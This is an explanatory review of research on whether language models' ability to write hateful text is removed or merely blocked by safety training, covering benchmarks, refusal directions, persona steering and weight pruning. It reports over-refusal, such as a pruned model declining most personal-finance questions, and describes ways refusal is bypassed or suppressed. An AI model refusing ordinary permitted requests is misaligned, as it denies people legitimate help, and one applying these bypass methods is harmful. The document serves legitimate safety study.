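Even fairly old models can easily write hate speech. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six of them for statements about 34 groups of people, with safeguards either intact or bypassed. Specialists in hate speech then labelled all 11,016 responses by hand as hateful, not hateful or declined. With safeguards intact, 340 of 3,672 responses were hateful, or about 9%. With safeguards bypassed, 3,301 of 7,344 were hateful, or about 45%. Half of the requests asked for positive or neutral statements, so neither figure was likely to approach 100%.

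The gap between 9% and 45% is only a rough measure of how much ability the models normally held back. Even with their safeguards bypassed, the models declined about a quarter of the requests, and they may well have been able to write what they declined.

The counts for individual models do not show a simple link between ability and failure to refuse. Across both conditions, GPT-4, the most capable of the six models, wrote 321 hateful responses and declined 789 times, while its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5 wrote 1,079 and declined 335 times. But OPT, a small model and one of the least capable, wrote only 310 hateful responses. The totals for GPT-4 and OPT were probably low for different reasons. The labellers agreed far less about OPT's responses than about GPT-4's, which suggests that many of OPT's were hard to interpret.

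Shen and colleagues used the same responses to test automatic detectors. Perspective API correctly identified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless responses but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. One reason is that 53% of GPT-4's harmless responses contained profanity, often to emphasize praise of a group, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Comparing models by toxicity score can therefore make one look more hateful than another because of its style.

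This matters for Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, who relied on Perspective API. In their study, published in January 2026, they gave seven older open models the beginnings of toxic and non-toxic passages and scored what the models wrote next. They measured toxic output and did not count refusals. Two of the models came in a base version and a version with instruction training:

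| Model | Toxic output after toxic prompts | Toxic output after non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 79.26% | 4.67% |

The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but some are higher than the maximum scores it reports, which is impossible for an average. They are more likely the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

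The base versions readily continued in the tone of their prompts. The trained versions did so less often, but still in most cases. A toxic output can also contain a refusal. In one continuation, the model completed an insult and then said it could not engage with that kind of language. The toxicity score counted this as a failure, though a keyword test would have counted it as a refusal.

An earlier study, *Decoding Hate* (Piot and Parapar, 2024), had already raised doubts about ability as an explanation. Piot and Parapar sent hateful messages to seven then-current models, without asking them to do anything in particular, and used a classifier to label the replies. On one collection of messages, 68% of Llama 2's replies were hateful, compared with about 5% of GPT-4's. They found no clear effect of model size, though the developers of the GPT and Gemini models had not disclosed their sizes.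 When they switched on a built-in safety instruction for Mistral 7B, its hateful replies fell from 59% to 27%, even though its weights, and therefore its ability, were the same in both cases.

All of these models are now old, so the figures mainly have historical value. They also show how much the results depend on the form of the test. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, a different version of Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to only 0.03% of the toxic ToxiGen prompts. Piot and Parapar's messages contained no request, so the model may have treated them as text to continue.

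The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models for its report *The Safety Divide*. Its researchers sent each model ten prompts on antisemitic or dangerous subjects, repeating each prompt ten times. They measured refusal and harmful output by searching the responses for keywords, and did not measure the models' ability. None of the open models refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and 14% of the responses to a request for Holocaust denial material were harmful. The best-scoring open model they ranked, Microsoft's Phi-4, refused 63% of the time. They left OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b out of most of the results because it refused almost everything, and they thought its nearly perfect score exaggerated its safety.

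The method is too crude for fine comparisons. The list of harmful keywords included "racist" and "discriminate", which a model would also use to explain what is wrong with a stereotype. ADL reviewed some responses by hand, but acknowledges that it may have misclassified others and calls the study exploratory.

ADL's most useful evidence on ability is a small comparison of three Phi models answering the same prompt. The smallest wrote nonsense. A larger one wrote better answers but repeated stereotypes from the prompt. The newer Phi-4 sometimes refused and sometimes advised the user to avoid stereotypes and keep to verified facts. If this is typical, a modest gain in ability can make a model more harmful when it has not learned to refuse, and better safety training can more than offset this. But the comparison used only one prompt, and ADL does not claim that the pattern is general.

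### Successive releases from the same developers

Models from one developer usually have more in common than models from different developers, so comparing a model with its successor removes some of the confounding. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared four such pairs. They used 726 prompts, half of which included images, that professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. They gave each successor the same prompts as its predecessor and collected 82,256 human ratings of the responses. They measured refusal and harmful output but not ability, and their categories were illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, with no separate category for hate.

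GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 4% of the text prompts and 7% of those with images, while GPT-5 did so for 26% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave harmful answers to less than 3% of both kinds of prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 19% to 20%. Both newer models also refused outright much less often than their predecessors. One would expect this pattern if greater ability weakened refusal.

The other two developers' models do not follow this pattern. Mistral's Pixtral Large gave harmful answers to 50% of the prompts with images, down from 72% for the much smaller Pixtral 12B, and its rate on text prompts was slightly lower. Alibaba's newer Qwen model refused somewhat more than the older one and gave harmful answers about as often. The size of the increases for GPT and Claude is also uncertain. In their summary, Ford and colleagues report overall rises of 8 and 10 percentage points, much smaller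 than their rates for the individual models imply, and a slight fall for GPT on text prompts. Different people rated the two generations, and they may have differed in what they considered harmful.

Refusals may also have fallen for a simpler reason: OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which are partial or high-level answers to requests that an older model might have declined. ADL tested the same two OpenAI models and found that refusals fell from 82% for GPT-4o to 69% for GPT-5, while harmful content rose from 0% to 26%. Some of that rise may come from the keyword test, because GPT-5 tended to discuss antisemitic ideas within its answers where GPT-4o had given a warning. GPT-5 was more capable, but OpenAI had also changed how it was supposed to respond, and comparing releases cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

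System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cover more recent releases under better-controlled conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes tests on difficult conversations that the company chose because its existing models did not handle them well. OpenAI tested Astra without the filters it normally runs with, and counted any response that followed its policies as safe, whether or not it was a refusal. Astra did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in every category and refused fewer harmless requests. On prompts that combined text with images, Astra scored lower than Sol on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

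Anthropic's recent results are mixed. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company described on 1 September as its most capable model, did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on single harmful requests and about as well in longer conversations. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the company's website, where the model receives extra safety instructions, it handled harmful requests better in both settings. These results cover harmful requests of all kinds, so they may not reflect how the models respond to requests for hate or harassment.

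OpenAI and Anthropic each released their most capable model in the same week. One model handled harmful requests at least as well as its predecessor, while the other did slightly worse on some of them. Greater capability evidently does not determine whether refusals get better or worse.

### What would be a better test?

Comparisons across models are much better at disproving sweeping claims than at ruling out moderate effects. GPT-4 declined more than twice as often as GPT-3.5, so not every gain in ability weakens refusal. But with 21 models, a measured correlation of −0.032 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, even if each model counts as independent evidence, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

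More models would narrow that range but would not remove the confounding. A developer with a large budget can afford both a more capable model and more thorough safety training, which would make capable models look better at refusing even if ability made refusal harder. Developers also differ in their policies, their training text and the extra instructions they give their models. Hateful text adds another difficulty, because almost every modern chatbot can write it. When ability hardly varies, comparing models can show little about its effects, just as a study of only professional basketball players would show little about whether height helps in the game.

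The better design is to vary the ability of a single model. Researchers could start with several copies that differ only in how well they write hateful text, and score that writing before safety training so that refusals don't affect the scores. They would then give every copy the same safety training and measure refusal over many rewordings and repeated samples of each request, including harmless requests to detect over-refusal. If the more able copies refused less reliably, ability would be the likely cause, because the developer, budget and policy would all be the same.

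Even with this design, it is hard to change one ability alone. A copy trained on less hateful text may be worse at both writing and recognising it, and poor recognition could by itself weaken refusal. The researchers would have to test recognition separately in every copy. They would also need to train several copies at each level of ability, because two runs of the same training can by chance produce models that refuse at different rates.

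## Does safety training remove the ability or block it?

Models differ in budgets, policies and training text as well as ability, so comparing whole models doesn't isolate ability. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by disabling one part of a single model and checking what the model can no longer do. If safety training erased the ability to write the racist tirade, a model with its refusal disabled should write a poor one or none. If training only blocked the ability, the tirade should be as fluent as it would have been before safety training.

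### Early evidence for a block

An influential early experiment studied toxic language rather than refusal. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the activations of GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019. This gave them a direction for toxicity, and they searched the network for components whose output points the same way. Each component has a key, which determines when it becomes active, and a value, which it then adds to the model's activation. The values they found made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting just one of them while the model ran lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

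Lee and colleagues then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of safety training. It trains the model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic components barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations just enough to keep those components inactive.

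For example, a component with the key (1, 0) is active when the first number of the activation is positive, as in (0.5, 2). If earlier layers now subtract 0.7 from the first number, the activation becomes (−0.2, 2) and the component adds almost nothing, even though it hasn't changed. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues adjusted only seven of the toxic components in the trained model, and its toxicity returned to 0.458.

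The details of this account turned out to be too simple. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the work on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They took each model from before DPO and set only its toxic components to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards it, so the improvement was a small difference between two large effects. But what each neuron adds to the activation was nearly identical before and after DPO, so this study doesn't suggest that training erased anything either.

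### The refusal direction

In the best-known work on refusal, also from 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction from a chatbot's activations for harmful and harmless instructions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, recounts that removing this direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. This seemed to confirm that safety training only puts an easily removed block on the ability to write harmful text, since a model that gives a fluent harmful answer as soon as one direction is gone must have had the ability all along.

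Refusal has since turned out to involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the model lacks a capability. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. But adding any of the directions had much the same effect, which suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a core.

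Refusal also depends on how the model represents its own character. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction from the steered model at a late layer brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. The persona direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so the persona did not simply cancel it out. However, only 42% of the steered model's responses were real compliance, and another 56% were incoherent or contained only fragments of harmful information.

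Refusal does not come entirely from safety training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Chatbot answers in the base models' training text may explain some of their refusals.

### How to find the weights behind a harmful answer

Experiments that switch refusal off show how strong the block is, but they show little about how the model produces harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues studied this by pruning weights. They first disabled refusal in a copy of each chatbot and collected the copy's answers to 412 harmful requests. Then they estimated how much each weight in the original chatbot helped to produce those answers.

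The estimate starts from the loss, which measures how unlikely the model finds a given response:

L = −ln P(response | request).

The score of a weight w is

I = w × ∂L/∂w,

where ∂L/∂w, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by about −w × ∂L/∂w, which is the score with its sign reversed. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. The score is −0.1, so removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. This weight helps to produce the answer. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. The sign therefore matters, and Orgad and colleagues pruned only weights with strongly negative scores, averaged over all the harmful answers.

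Many of these weights also help with harmless tasks. A weight that supports English grammar, for example, makes both a tirade and a recipe more likely. The researchers therefore made a second list of the weights that mattered most for 412 ordinary instructions and their answers. This time they ignored the sign, to protect any weight with a large effect. They then pruned only the weights that were on the first list but not the second. If weights A, B and C matter for harmful answers and weights B and D for harmless ones, only A and C are pruned. They chose the lengths of the two lists on separate validation requests, aiming for little harmful output and little loss of accuracy on trivia questions.

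The score is only an approximation because it rates each weight separately, and removing thousands of weights together can have effects that their individual scores do not predict. The score is used to choose which weights to prune, and the evidence comes from how the model behaves afterward.

### What the pruned models could no longer write

In their main experiments, Orgad and colleagues removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights from each of three chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. That is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. They tested the models on requests from a different collection, in five categories that included hate speech, and graded the responses with the StrongREJECT score. If a model refused, its response wouldn't show whether it had lost the ability, so they used eight test conditions that suppress or bypass refusal.

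Harmfulness fell sharply in nearly all of them. Pruned models that could still refuse usually did, even where the original models complied. When refusal was also disabled, the pruned models often wrote repetitive or meaningless text. They could still write in general, since their answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before.

Pruning is better described as damaging the ability than as removing it. In the harshest condition, which combined two ways of suppressing refusal, Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.13 and the 32-billion-weight one scored 0.46, which still means a good deal of usable harmful content.

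Orgad and colleagues also filled the context with more and more examples of harmful exchanges, which is close to the situation in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, where a prompt accumulates evidence for bad behaviour. The unpruned 14-billion-weight Qwen model's score rose from 0.08 to 0.29, but the pruned version never scored above about 0.02. The larger Qwen model behaved similarly. The pruned Llama model, however, started near zero, climbed to 0.28 and ended at 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the unpruned version. So after pruning, a longer harmful context did not lead the two Qwen models to give more useful harmful answers, at least up to the lengths tested. We can't tell from the scores whether the context stopped pushing these models towards bad behaviour, or pushed them just as hard but they could no longer write anything useful.

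### Malware and hate speech share weights

A model could use different weights for each kind of harm. To test this, Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using requests from one category and measured the effect on another. They left out requests that belonged to both categories. For example, when they compared malware with privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

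Weights chosen from malware requests alone also substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The same was true of almost every other pair of categories. The lists of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with one another, but hardly at all with the list for trivia questions.

Because dangerous instructions and hateful text depend on some of the same weights, it is more reasonable to apply results about the first to the second. Writing working malware takes very different knowledge from knowing slurs and stereotypes, so the shared weights probably don't store either kind. It seems more likely that they help the model continue an answer of a kind it has learned to avoid. If so, the results are most relevant when a user explicitly asks for a hateful tirade. They are less informative about a biased hiring recommendation or an insult that a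 model adds to a story unprompted, because the model may not treat these as harmful answers.

### Could any damage have done this?

Large models can usually lose a few weights without noticeable effects, but some weights matter far more than others. To test whether their choice of weights mattered, Orgad and colleagues also pruned random sets of weights. Each set matched the original in the number of weights taken from each part of each layer and in the sizes of those weights. Pruning these random sets changed neither harmfulness nor general performance.

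They also kept the highest-scoring weights and removed the next group instead. This reduced harmfulness by less, and the difference was largest in the harshest test condition and in the Qwen models. Higher-scoring weights therefore contribute more to harmfulness, but lower-scoring ones also contribute, so there is no sharp boundary around a set of "harm weights".

The method does not separate every ability from the rest. Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual knowledge, choosing weights that helped the models answer trivia questions. As the models lost factual accuracy, they lost the ability to give harmful answers at about the same rate, so factual knowledge was not separable in the way that harmful writing was.

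This comparison is useful but not entirely fair. A good harmful answer often needs facts, so a model that has lost its facts will give worse harmful answers. Factual knowledge is also unusually broad, and a narrower ability, such as writing sonnets or giving cooking instructions, would have been a harder test of whether harm is special. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities may be just as separable.

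The pruned weights are necessary for much of the harmful output, but they can't produce it alone. When the researchers kept only these weights and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working. A tirade also requires grammar, vocabulary and a knowledge of prejudice, and the model uses most of these for harmless writing too.

### What else the models lost

Scores on most general benchmarks fell only slightly after pruning. Accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 0.68 to 0.64 for Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 for the smaller Qwen model. Instruction-following scores fell most, partly because the pruned models refused more often. The models could still largely recognise and explain harm, though testing this properly required getting around their extra refusals.

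The over-refusal was severe in at least one area, personal finance, which is close to requests that chatbots learn to decline, such as those for insider trading strategies. Llama refused 2.3% of Orgad and colleagues' harmless questions about personal finance before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models hardly ever refused, but they began to apologise before answering, the smaller model in 73.0% of responses and the larger one in 45.9%.

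Standard benchmarks contain few questions of this kind, so they understate the damage pruning does. A pruned chatbot might do nearly as well on mathematics as before but be useless to someone asking about a pension. Similarly, a model pruned to prevent hateful text might refuse to discuss racism, religion or the history of a persecuted group. The experiments did not measure over-refusal on those subjects, but the finance results give good reason to expect it.

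The extra refusals also complicate the main finding. In tests where the model can still refuse, part of the drop in harmfulness comes from these refusals rather than a weaker ability to write harmful text. Only the tests with refusal disabled measure that ability by itself, and the most harmful output remained in those tests.

### Before and after safety training

If safety training only blocks harmful writing, it should leave the model's underlying abilities unchanged, and pruning should separate harmful writing from other abilities equally well before and after the training. Orgad and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. It is followed by DPO and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

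For each stage, they looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness that cost no more than 0.10 in trivia accuracy. These are the results with refusal suppressed:

| Last stage completed | Harmfulness before pruning | Harmfulness after pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.03 | 95.6% |

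The scores before pruning are nearly the same at all three stages. Once the model no longer refused, it could give harmful answers about as well after preference training as before, so there is no sign that the later stages removed the ability. This agrees with the 2024 studies.

The reductions are very different, though. After supervised training alone, pruning could not reduce harmful writing much without also damaging general knowledge. After preference training, it could remove nearly all harmful writing with the same loss of general knowledge. Preference training therefore changed something behind the block. It seems to have made the ability to write harmful text easier to separate from the model's other abilities. Someone who gets past the block still finds that ability intact, but pruning can now remove it and leave most of the rest.

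Orgad and colleagues call this mechanistic compression, meaning that the model comes to rely on a smaller and more separable set of weights for harmful answers. This is compatible with the finding that DPO hardly changes any weights, because a weight's score depends on its gradient as well as its size. If a weight stays at 0.5 while its gradient goes from −0.02 to −0.2, its score becomes ten times as large. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network could therefore make a weight much more important for harmful answers without changing the weight itself.

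Supervised training seems to have mainly blocked the ability to write harmful text rather than removed it. Pruning the OLMo model after supervised training cut harmfulness by 82.4% when the model could still refuse, but its refusal rate also rose from 46% to 96%. With refusal suppressed, most of that reduction disappeared. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed the same pattern. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 90.4% when it could refuse and by 39.7% when it could not. Learning to follow instructions is therefore not enough to produce the separation.

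The evidence suggests but does not establish that preference training causes the change. The OLMo stages come in a fixed order and differ in their data and amount of training as well as in method. A controlled comparison would further train copies of one model for equally long, with and without safety examples, but Orgad and colleagues did not run one. The allowance of 0.10 is also generous for a model that answered only about 44% of the trivia questions correctly. With an allowance of 0.05, the reductions were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%, so the jump after preference training remains but reinforcement learning brings no further improvement. All these figures come from requests in the same collection that the researchers used to choose the weights, so they probably overstate the effect on unfamiliar requests.

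Base models from other families fit the pattern less neatly. In tests where the models could still refuse, and with the same allowance of 0.10, pruning reduced harmfulness by at most 57.2% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 94.9% in the chat version. But in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the reduction reached 97.2%. That model also gave refusals or warnings in 48% of cases before pruning, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that its original training text included safety examples. If so, base models in this family are too similar to safety-trained ones for a clean comparison.

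### A narrow block in front of a widespread ability

The block and the ability also differ in where they are located in the model. Orgad and colleagues had identified a set of weights for each. For each set, they looked for the shortest continuous range of layers where pruning only the weights in that range had about the same effect as pruning the whole set.

For refusal, a few layers around the middle of the network or somewhat later were enough: 5 of 32 in Llama, 6 of 48 in the smaller Qwen model and 7 of 64 in the larger one. For harmful writing, Llama needed a range of 16 layers, half the model. The best range of 8 layers lowered its harmful-writing score only from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, even half the layers fell well short of the full effect on harmful writing.

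The researchers used their own pruning method in the search for harmful writing, but the search for refusal used an older method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights. So although refusal is concentrated in a few layers, it does not necessarily depend on few weights. Harmful writing depends on a very small number of weights scattered through much of the network.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) used causal mediation analysis, which traces how much of an effect passes through each part of a model, and concluded that harmful writing arises in the later layers. In Llama, by contrast, pruning the selected weights in the first half of the network had most of the effect of pruning them all, while pruning those in the second half had no effect on harmfulness. The two results could both be right if the early layers prepare the harmful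 answer and the later ones put it into words. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat any one method's account of where harmful writing arises as final.

When a block sits in only a few layers, anything that disrupts those layers, or keeps their signal from reaching the output, exposes nearly the full ability. Zhong and Li's compliant persona, for example, seems to interfere with refusal after the model has computed it. This weakness helps explain why models can refuse so often in ordinary use but so unreliably when someone tries to bypass the refusal.

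The reorganisation caused by safety training does not make up for this weakness, because the separable weights keep working until someone removes them. Once its refusal was gone, the OLMo model was as harmful after preference training as it had been before. But the reorganisation gives developers an opportunity to prune those weights. Safety training mostly makes refusal fail less often, and pruning could also make each failure less harmful.

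If refusal fails once in 100 attempts and each failure produces an answer that scores 0.67, the average score is 0.0067. Pruning that halves the score of each failure would lower the average to about 0.0034, and making refusal fail only once in 1,000 attempts would lower it to 0.00067. But in a situation where refusal fails every time, only pruning still helps, so the two protections are most useful together. Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models work, not as a finished defence. The over-refusal on financial questions alone would keep most developers from using this kind of pruning as it stands.

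### Does the pattern hold for larger models?

The ability to write harmful text became easier to separate from general ability as models grew. Orgad and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 chatbots of four sizes in a test where the models could still refuse. At 1.5 billion weights, the researchers could not reduce harmfulness without an equivalent loss of general ability. At 7 billion they could, but the loss was still considerable, and at 14 and 32 billion it was much smaller.

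If this trend continues, the largest commercial chatbots might be the easiest to prune, but the trend is less clear when refusal is disabled. On unfamiliar requests in the harshest condition, the pruned 32-billion-weight model scored 0.46 and the 14-billion-weight one only 0.13. The researchers did not search for the best settings for each model, so this difference may reflect the settings they chose as much as model size. Nobody has published the same experiment on a model as large as those leading companies now offer, and outsiders can't run it because they don't have the weights.

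### Relearning what pruning took away

Orgad and colleagues trained their pruned models on a small set of harmful requests and answers, and the models regained much of their ability to write harmful text. Such a small set could not have taught them everything they then wrote about malware, fraud and hatred. Most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning, and the training restored the models' ability to use it.

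The recovery was only partial, and the usual score, StrongREJECT, made it look more complete than it was. A second grading model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. After the same harmful training, the unpruned models had a median rating of 9, while many more of the pruned models' answers rated between 1 and 4. These answers often had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful answer but little content. When asked for a poem praising genocide in the Second World War, the unpruned model praised it, and the pruned model condemned it as the murder of six million Jews. StrongREJECT wrongly rated the condemnation as more harmful, scoring it 0.47 and the praise 0.36.

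Further training can weaken the effect of pruning even when the training examples are harmless. After training on ordinary instructions, the pruned Llama model was still 88% less harmful than an unpruned one with the same training, but the difference was 59% for the smaller Qwen model and 32% for the larger one. Pruning therefore offers the most protection when the developer controls the weights and users can only send text. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it and, intentionally or not, restore part of what the developer removed.

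Ordinary safety training also leaves traces of a model's earlier training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave some small Qwen1.5 models only safety training. They trained others on 1,000 harmful answers first, then gave them the same safety training. Both groups almost never gave harmful answers afterward. But when the researchers trained both groups on the same new harmful examples, the models that had been trained on harmful answers before became harmful faster.

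They also found a difference before this last step. Using a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely, they listed 20 candidate words at various points in the models' safe answers and counted those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. The models that had once been harmful had more of these words, by at most about 0.11 per list on average. This difference is too small to predict how a particular model will behave, but it shows that two models can refuse equally often and still differ internally. The models were small and several years old, and it is unclear whether longer or more varied safety training would remove the difference.

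Training can also target more than refusal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a model against classifiers that detect harmfulness from its activations. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal they had removed. It readily answered a request for bomb-making instructions. After the training, it still did not refuse the request, but it interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In this case, the harmless answer did not depend on a refusal that someone could remove, though a single example can't establish how reliable the method is.

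## Do recognising harm and producing it use the same parts of a model?

Developers of moderation tools need a model that can spot a racist tirade and explain what is wrong with it, and many would prefer that it couldn't write one. Whether this is possible depends on how much these abilities rely on the same parts of the model.

A model might use the same knowledge about harm, such as what slurs mean and which stereotypes people attach to different groups, to write abuse, recognise it and refuse to write it. If so, damage that stops the model from writing abuse should also make it worse at recognising and explaining it. Alternatively, writing and recognising abuse might rely on separate systems, so that damage to either one leaves the other intact.

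An intermediate possibility is that the model keeps its knowledge in one place but has a separate route from that knowledge to each use of it. Damaging a route would disable one ability, while damaging the knowledge would disable them all. Some people who lose fluent speech after a stroke still understand most of what they hear. This shows that speaking needs something that listening does not, but it doesn't show that the two rely on separate knowledge of the language.

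### What a model still recognises after pruning

Orgad and colleagues tested four abilities: writing harmful answers, refusing, detecting harm in a yes-or-no test and explaining it. For explanation, the prompt told the model that a request was harmful and asked why, and another language model graded the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then used their pruning method on one ability at a time and measured all four again. These are the results of pruning the weights for harmful writing:

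| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.18 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Both models lost nearly all their harmful output in this test but could still tell most harmful requests from harmless ones. On an equal mix of the two, Llama's accuracy would fall from 98.5% to 84% and Qwen's from 99.5% to 89%, while guessing would give 50%. If these abilities all depended on the same parts of the model, recognition should have suffered much more.

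After the pruning, Llama's mistakes were almost all false alarms. It flagged a third of innocent requests, which is too many for a useful moderator. It may have become more likely to label any request harmful, which would fit its new tendency to avoid discussing personal finance, or it may have become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from innocent ones. We can't tell which from the figures, because Llama already caught nearly every harmful request before the pruning.

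Llama retained more of its ability to explain than Qwen did. Qwen's explanation score fell by 1.1 points, almost as much as the 1.3 points it lost when Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for explanation itself.

The detection and explanation scores in the table come from tests that prevented the models from refusing. When the models could refuse, the pruned Qwen model refused 91% of the detection questions and 99% of the requests for an explanation. The pruned Llama model refused 18% of the detection questions and every request for an explanation. The pruned models still had most of the knowledge, but an ordinary user would rarely have been able to get it from them.

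The table also overstates the loss of harmful writing, because the pruned models could still refuse in this test. In the harshest condition, with refusal disabled, Llama's score fell by only about half. Pruning therefore caused a large but incomplete loss of harmful writing and a modest loss of recognition. The experiment also tested recognition only on requests, which usually state their purpose. It did not include posts that attack a group by allusion, which are harder to recognise.

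The weights for the four abilities barely overlapped. Orgad and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights that two sets have in common by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Every pair of abilities scored below 0.033. Two sets of 50,000 weights with that score would have about 3,200 weights in common. This low overlap shows only that the more specialised weights mostly differ, because the method leaves out any weight that matters a lot for ordinary tasks. Writing harmful text and recognising it could still share a great deal of general knowledge about language and people.

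### Damage in the other direction

Harmful writing and refusal can each be impaired without impairing the other. Pruning the weights for harmful writing raised Llama's refusal rate from 85% to 99%. Pruning its refusal weights lowered the rate to 6%, and the model then wrote harmful answers freely, with a score of 0.73.

The evidence is less complete for harmful writing and recognition. Orgad and colleagues could not find weights in Llama whose removal damaged harm detection without damaging much else. As they pruned more weights, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together and eventually all collapsed. Detection in Llama seems to depend on the same weights as ordinary language use, which may be why it survived so well when they pruned the weights for harmful writing.

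Pruning did remove detection in Qwen. The share of harmful requests that the model called harmful fell from 99% to zero. Its explanations of harm still scored 4.5 out of 5, so it had lost little of its knowledge of the subject. It may have lost something more trivial, such as the tendency to answer "yes". Its average accuracy on a set of general language tasks, which includes yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Its harmfulness score fell from 0.17 to 0.07, but the score started too low for this drop to be strong evidence about harmful writing.

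There is good evidence that a model can lose the ability to write harmful text while mostly keeping the ability to recognise it, but much weaker evidence for the reverse. The ability to write harmful text might simply be easier to damage.

Some other results fit poorly with four separate systems. Pruning refusal also damaged recognition, in opposite ways in the two models. Llama classified 39% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, while Qwen recognised only 63% of harmful requests, down from 99%. Explanation quality fell to 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen, partly because the models tended to carry out harmful requests instead of explaining what was wrong with them.

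An older and much more destructive way of pruning refusal left Qwen recognising only 18% of harmful requests, and its explanations became strange. The stated problem with a request about pirating software was that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. The stated problem with a plan to hijack other people's computers was that it would be expensive and time-consuming, and with a request for a message encouraging suicide, that it contained a typing error. The model could still write harmful answers fluently, which is some evidence that a model can lose much of its ability to recognise harm and still produce it. However, the pruning removed so many weights that it is hard to tell what else it damaged.

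The best evidence for a shared store comes from pruning explanation in Llama. The model's explanations and harmful answers both became mostly incoherent. It called only 17% of harmful requests harmful and gave no clear answer about most of the rest. Its answers to trivia questions were as accurate and coherent as before. One would expect damage to a shared store to disrupt every task involving harm and leave trivia intact, as happened here. In Qwen, by contrast, pruning explanation left the detection of harmful requests at 99% and made harmful answers more likely.

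The results favour a partial overlap between the parts of a model that recognise harm and the parts that produce it. Writing harmful text depends on some weights that recognition mostly does not need. Recognition, explanation and refusal are harder to separate, and how hard varies between models.

### Judging a request and refusing it

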